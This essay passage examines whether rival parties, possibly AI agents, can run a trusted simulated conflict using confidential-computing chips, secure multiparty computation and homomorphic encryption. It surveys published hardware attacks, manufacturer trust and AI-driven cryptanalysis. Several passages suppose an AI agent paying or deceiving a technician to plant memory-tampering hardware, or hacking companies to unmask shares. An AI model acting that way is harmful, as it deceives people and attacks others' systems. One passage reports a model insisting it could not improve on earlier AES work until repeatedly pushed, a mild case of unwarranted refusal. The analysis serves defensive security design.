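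B could cheat by buying a genuine Intel server and extracting its attestation key. B then uses the key to sign a false report that the agreed simulation is running in a protected virtual machine, and includes its own public key in the report. A checks the signatures, the program's hash and its own random number, and finds nothing wrong. When A encrypts its strength of 60 with B's public key and sends it, B decrypts it and replies with any verdict it chooses.

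Even without an attestation key, B could falsify the verdict. On the AMD machine, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside the protected virtual machine. If B extracted the verdict's signing key the same way, it could sign a 0.4 in place of a 0.6.

These attacks work because the chips always encrypt the same value at the same address to the same ciphertext. They do not break AES, the cipher that encrypts the memory. Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers avoided this repetition, but it could protect only 512 megabytes, and server customers wanted up to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption in existing processors with an update.

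A simulated war between a few thousand machines would fit easily in 512 megabytes. A chip designed for A and B could therefore use the stronger encryption, but they would have to persuade somebody to make it. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, notes that Intel has discontinued the older design, partly because it was slow.

### What Intel and AMD promise

Intel and AMD don't dispute these results. In its reply to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said its memory encryption offers only limited protection against someone with physical access, and that it would not register the attacks as vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position for newer processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD does not plan to release a fix, because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP.

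This exclusion may be reasonable for a hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company, which has little to gain from attacking its customer's data and a lot to lose if caught. But if B owns the server, the excluded attacker is the one A is worried about. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is the threat these products are supposed to withstand.

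B can also get physical access without owning the server. According to SecurityWeek, the Battering RAM researchers mention rogue cloud employees, technicians, police and people who tamper with memory modules before delivery. An AI agent would need a person or a robot to install the device, but it could pay or deceive a technician. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack. This is only mildly reassuring, since KU Leuven says Battering RAM leaves no trace.

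### What researchers found in 2026

In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues disclosed a more powerful attack on the same products in *DDRop*, using a board that costs less than $200. The attack made a server silently discard data that the processor was trying to write to memory, so the processor went on using the old values. Suppose strong B's strength falls from 90 to 50 during the simulated war. If the 50 never reaches memory, the program may carry on with the 90. SEV-SNP's table of memory pages prevents a hypervisor from restoring old data, but it can't detect a write lost outside the processor.

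The consequences were worst for Intel TDX. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers read a protected virtual machine's memory, copied all of it in debug mode and then restored the original data to hide the attack. They also changed the stored hash that identifies the program, so a machine under their control could pass as a trusted one. They demonstrated the memory reading and the debug mode only with TDX's default memory setting, so A might get some protection by insisting on the stricter one. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD was more limited and that a simple software patch isn't possible. Both manufacturers again noted that the attack requires physical access.

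Other attacks need no physical access, which makes them more useful to an AI agent:

- StackWarp lets someone who controls the host run code inside a protected AMD virtual machine. AMD issued updates for its main server chips in 2025, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026).
- Fabricked lets a malicious host read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that it worked every time.
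- XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack with similar results, which the researchers disclosed in September.
- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the root secret behind the signing keys of AMD's third-generation server chips. Anyone who has the root secret can presumably also derive the new key that comes with each firmware update.

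Academic researchers found and published all of these flaws. Firmware updates can fix some of them, and A can refuse reports from chips that haven't been updated. But a capable rival that found a flaw would have strong reason to keep it secret for use in a crisis, and A can't ask for a fix to a flaw that only B knows about.

### A manufacturer that favours one side

A and B must trust the chip's manufacturer even if the chip is flawless. Sakurai notes that the manufacturer knows either the chip's attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives it. The manufacturer could therefore forge reports without attacking anything, and A could not tell them from real ones. It could also build a back door into the chip.

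Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies. If the United States government ran B, it might be able to order one of them to help and to keep the order secret. A company might also help voluntarily if B's owner were one of its largest customers. The fear of losing other customers would normally discourage this, but only if the company expected someone to find out.

The same concern has come up in ordinary cloud computing. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, and some researchers question whether confidential computing can make European clouds independent, because customers still have to trust the hardware manufacturer.

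### Putting the server in neutral hands

If physical access is the main weakness, A and B could put the server in a building that neither controls. They would then need evidence beyond an attestation report, which doesn't show whether they are communicating with that server or with one on B's premises.

Sakurai's solution uses the unique identification number in every confidential processor. The custodian signs a certificate for the number of each chip it looks after, and A compares the certified number with the one in the attestation report. If B steals a key from its own chip, the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the number of B's chip, which doesn't match the custodian's certificate. The check takes about five milliseconds. Intel offers a similar system, and AMD gives registered cloud companies special signing keys that identify their machines. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps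 a shared list of chips and their locations. It can require members to inspect a machine in person or attach a tag that shows signs of tampering, and a majority must approve each entry.

All of these show who looks after the machine, but not whether the custodian is honest or careful. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the custodian's machines, including through the supply chain. If B extracted a chip's key before the custodian bought it, the number would still match. Sakurai suggests resetting the chip's identity data on arrival to prevent this. A locked room also doesn't stop Fabricked or Mior if B can hack the custodian's hypervisor over the network.

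A and B could guard one server together instead. They might buy ten from ordinary shops, choose one at random to use, and take the other nine apart to look for added circuits. If B had tampered with one of the ten, there would be only a 1 in 10 chance that they chose it, and otherwise they would probably find the added circuit. But taking a server apart wouldn't reveal a change made inside the processor at the factory.

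Both sides could seal the server's case and watch it during the run. A broken seal would show A that someone had opened the case, but by then B might already have A's secrets. A case that cuts the power when opened would be better, because the chip would then lose the key to its encrypted memory. After the run, A and B could destroy the server in front of witnesses, so that nobody could extract the keys later.

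### Splitting secrets between different chips

A and B can also avoid relying on any single chip. Suppose A splits its 60 into random-looking shares of 17 and 43, as in the earlier secret-sharing example, and a weak B splits its 40 into 75 and 66. They send the 17 and the 75 to an Intel machine and the other two shares to an AMD machine. The machines run the simulation together by secure multiparty computation. Someone who breaks into the Intel machine sees only 17 and 75, and learns nothing from them about either side's strength.

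The protocol has to withstand malicious parties, because an attacker who forges an attestation report can replace one machine's program with their own. This makes the computation as slow as ordinary MPC, so A and B lose most of the speed advantage of trusted hardware.

Splitting helps much less if both chips have the same flaw. Suppose each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. But if half of each chip's risk comes from a shared weakness, both fail about 5% of the time. TEE.fail and DDRop suggest that the second case is more realistic, because each affected both Intel and AMD. So A and B should also keep the machines in different buildings with different custodians, and preferably use chips from manufacturers in different countries.

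They could go further by each keeping their own shares on a chip in their own building, with the two chips running a protocol such as SPDZ between them. If B breaks its own chip, it becomes an ordinary malicious party in the protocol and sees only its own shares. To learn A's secrets, it would have to break into A's building or computers, or break the cryptography. The chips still make cheating harder, and they can help with fairness by hiding intermediate results from their owners.

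### Claude and the weakening of HAWK

The strength of the cryptography is also less certain now that AI systems have become good at cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported two attacks by its model Claude Mythos Preview. The more important attack was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by the American standards agency NIST and had survived two years of expert review.

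Mythos found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that effectively halves the length of its keys. For the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. The attack doesn't make the larger versions practical to break. Doubling the size of the keys would restore the security, but would also remove much of HAWK's advantage over other schemes.

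The discovery took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for the model. The person supervising it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The human advice was mostly about project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. The attack needed no radically new mathematics. Mythos applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, which suggests that a similarly thorough search might find weaknesses in other schemes.

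The second attack was on a weakened form of AES, with seven rounds of mixing instead of the 10 that the full cipher uses with a 128-bit key. Mythos made the best attack on this version 200 to 800 times faster, but the full cipher is unaffected. Even against the seven-round version, an attacker would have to get the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages with the same key, which would take more than a million years at a billion billion messages a second.

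Mythos found this attack with even less help. It first insisted that it could not improve on earlier work on AES, so a researcher told it several times to look for something harder and more original. The central idea came three days after the last of these messages. Two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month checking the result, whereas anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers a key. This makes the HAWK result stronger evidence, since Anthropic has an interest in making its model look capable.

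Among its early results on other ciphers, Anthropic reports that Mythos recovered keys for a 13-round version of LEA, a 24-round cipher for small devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer. The best previous attack needed about 2^86 steps. To track such progress, Anthropic and researchers at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin built CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers for testing AI models. A and B can use a public benchmark to see what known models can do, but its results won't cover a model that B hasn't published.

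### Confidence in lattice problems

HAWK and fully homomorphic encryption both use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of finding how to rotate one lattice to match another. Homomorphic encryption usually depends on a different problem, learning with errors. The attack on HAWK doesn't solve that problem, and Anthropic says the attack doesn't affect lattice-based cryptography in general.

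A and B still have reason to be cautious. The fastest homomorphic schemes use lattices with extra structure, which makes the keys smaller and the arithmetic faster. Nobody has published a way to exploit this structure at the sizes in use, but HAWK also had extra structure, and its symmetry went unnoticed until Mythos found it.

Ciphers like AES are safer in this respect because their designers can scramble the data however they like, as long as someone with the key can undo it. Public-key and homomorphic encryption need mathematical problems with enough structure to compute with, and cryptographers know only a few of these.

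A public competition works because the people who find a flaw announce it. Researchers broke SIKE, an earlier candidate in NIST's process, in an hour on a laptop, and everyone could then stop using it. If B broke learning with errors, B would instead keep quiet and encourage A to join a simulation that relies on it. The lack of a published break is therefore weaker evidence that a scheme is safe when one party might have broken it in secret.

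A and B can leave a safety margin by using larger keys than experts recommend. Doubling the keys would have cancelled out Mythos's improvement against HAWK. Larger keys would also slow the encrypted simulation, and no practical key size would help if B found a truly fast way to break the cipher. For ordinary messages, they could encrypt twice with unrelated ciphers, so that B would have to break both. This doesn't work for the homomorphic calculation, because the machine has to compute on the encrypted numbers.

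### Protocols that need no hard problem

Ben-Or and colleagues' protocols rely on private channels and an honest majority instead of a hard mathematical problem, so even an opponent with unlimited computing power can't break them. To tolerate one cheating outsider, A and B need four outsiders in all, or three with Beaver's method and a channel that guarantees everyone receives the same message.

The private channels need care, because ordinary internet encryption relies on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. To avoid relying on that, the outsiders could exchange long lists of random numbers by courier beforehand. Each outsider would add a new number from the list to each message and never reuse it, which hides the message as completely as a secret share does. If each outsider sends each of the others one 64-bit number per multiplication, the 20 million multiplications in the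 small simulated war would use about a gigabyte of random numbers in all, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

Two parties can't compute even a simple function this way on their own, but an outside dealer can help them before the dispute begins. The dealer prepares a stock of Beaver triples, gives A and B their halves and destroys its own copy. A and B can then use the triples without relying on a problem being hard to solve. The dealer never sees either side's strength and doesn't need to know what the simulation is about. For 20 million multiplications, each side would have to store about a gigabyte of triples and tags.

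In both cases, A and B trust people or organisations instead of mathematics. If the dealer kept a copy of the triples and sold it to B, B could unmask everything A had entered. A majority of the outsiders could do the same by pooling their shares. For an AI agent, hacking three companies may be easier than breaking learning with errors.

### Messages that B keeps

B can store every message from the run and try to decrypt it later. If A sent its network maps in homomorphically encrypted form, B can read them if it breaks the encryption while the maps are still useful. Garbled circuits and SPDZ have the same weakness. With trusted hardware, B could record A's encrypted input and wait for a way to extract the chip's private key, unless the program had already destroyed that key.

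A later break does less harm to signatures than to encryption. If B learns to forge a HAWK signature two years after the run, it can't change a verdict that both sides have already acted on. A and B can replace a broken signature scheme before their next run, but they can't take back encrypted messages they have already sent. They should therefore put their largest safety margins into the encryption.

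The security margin needed depends on how long the secrets matter. An exploit loses most of its value once someone fixes the flaw. A count of machines may be out of date in a year, but the layout of a network or the principle behind a weapon could stay useful for much longer. An AI agent's own code might be the longest-lasting secret, and A would expose its code if it sent a copy of itself to negotiate in a sealed environment.

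If B has a 5% chance each year of finding a way to decrypt the messages, a secret that matters for two years has about a 10% chance of leaking in time to hurt A, and one that matters for ten years has about a 40% chance. Nobody knows the real yearly chance, and it may be rising. Anthropic says that within a year, language models went from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed over years of review.

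A can limit the damage by entering as few lasting secrets as possible. For example, it could enter an exploit's chance of success instead of the exploit. But B then has less reason to believe the number, since the simulation can't test the exploit.

### Faults in the code

B may be able to exploit a programming mistake without breaking a cipher. Before Mythos found the flaw in HAWK, Anthropic had used the model to find vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries. Those were mistakes in the code, not the algorithms. Software for MPC and homomorphic encryption probably contains more undiscovered mistakes than the libraries that protect websites, because it is newer and far fewer people use it.

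A mistake in this code would be particularly dangerous because A has to process messages that B has written. If one malformed message let B take control of the computer that runs A's side of the protocol, B could copy A's unencrypted inputs from it. Finding such a bug could easily cost B less than the $100,000 that Anthropic spent on HAWK.

A has the same tools for finding bugs and can use them before the run, but it has to find every serious bug, while B needs only one that A missed. A mathematical proof that the code meets its specification would rule out whole classes of bugs. It would not have prevented TEE.fail, because the flaw was in the memory encryption underneath the code. Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from a widely used library even though it was written to take the same time whatever the key was.

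A should therefore run the protocol on a separate computer that contains only what the simulation needs and can communicate only with B's machine. If B took control of it, B would still get A's inputs, but not access to the rest of A's network. A could wipe or destroy the computer as soon as the verdict arrived.
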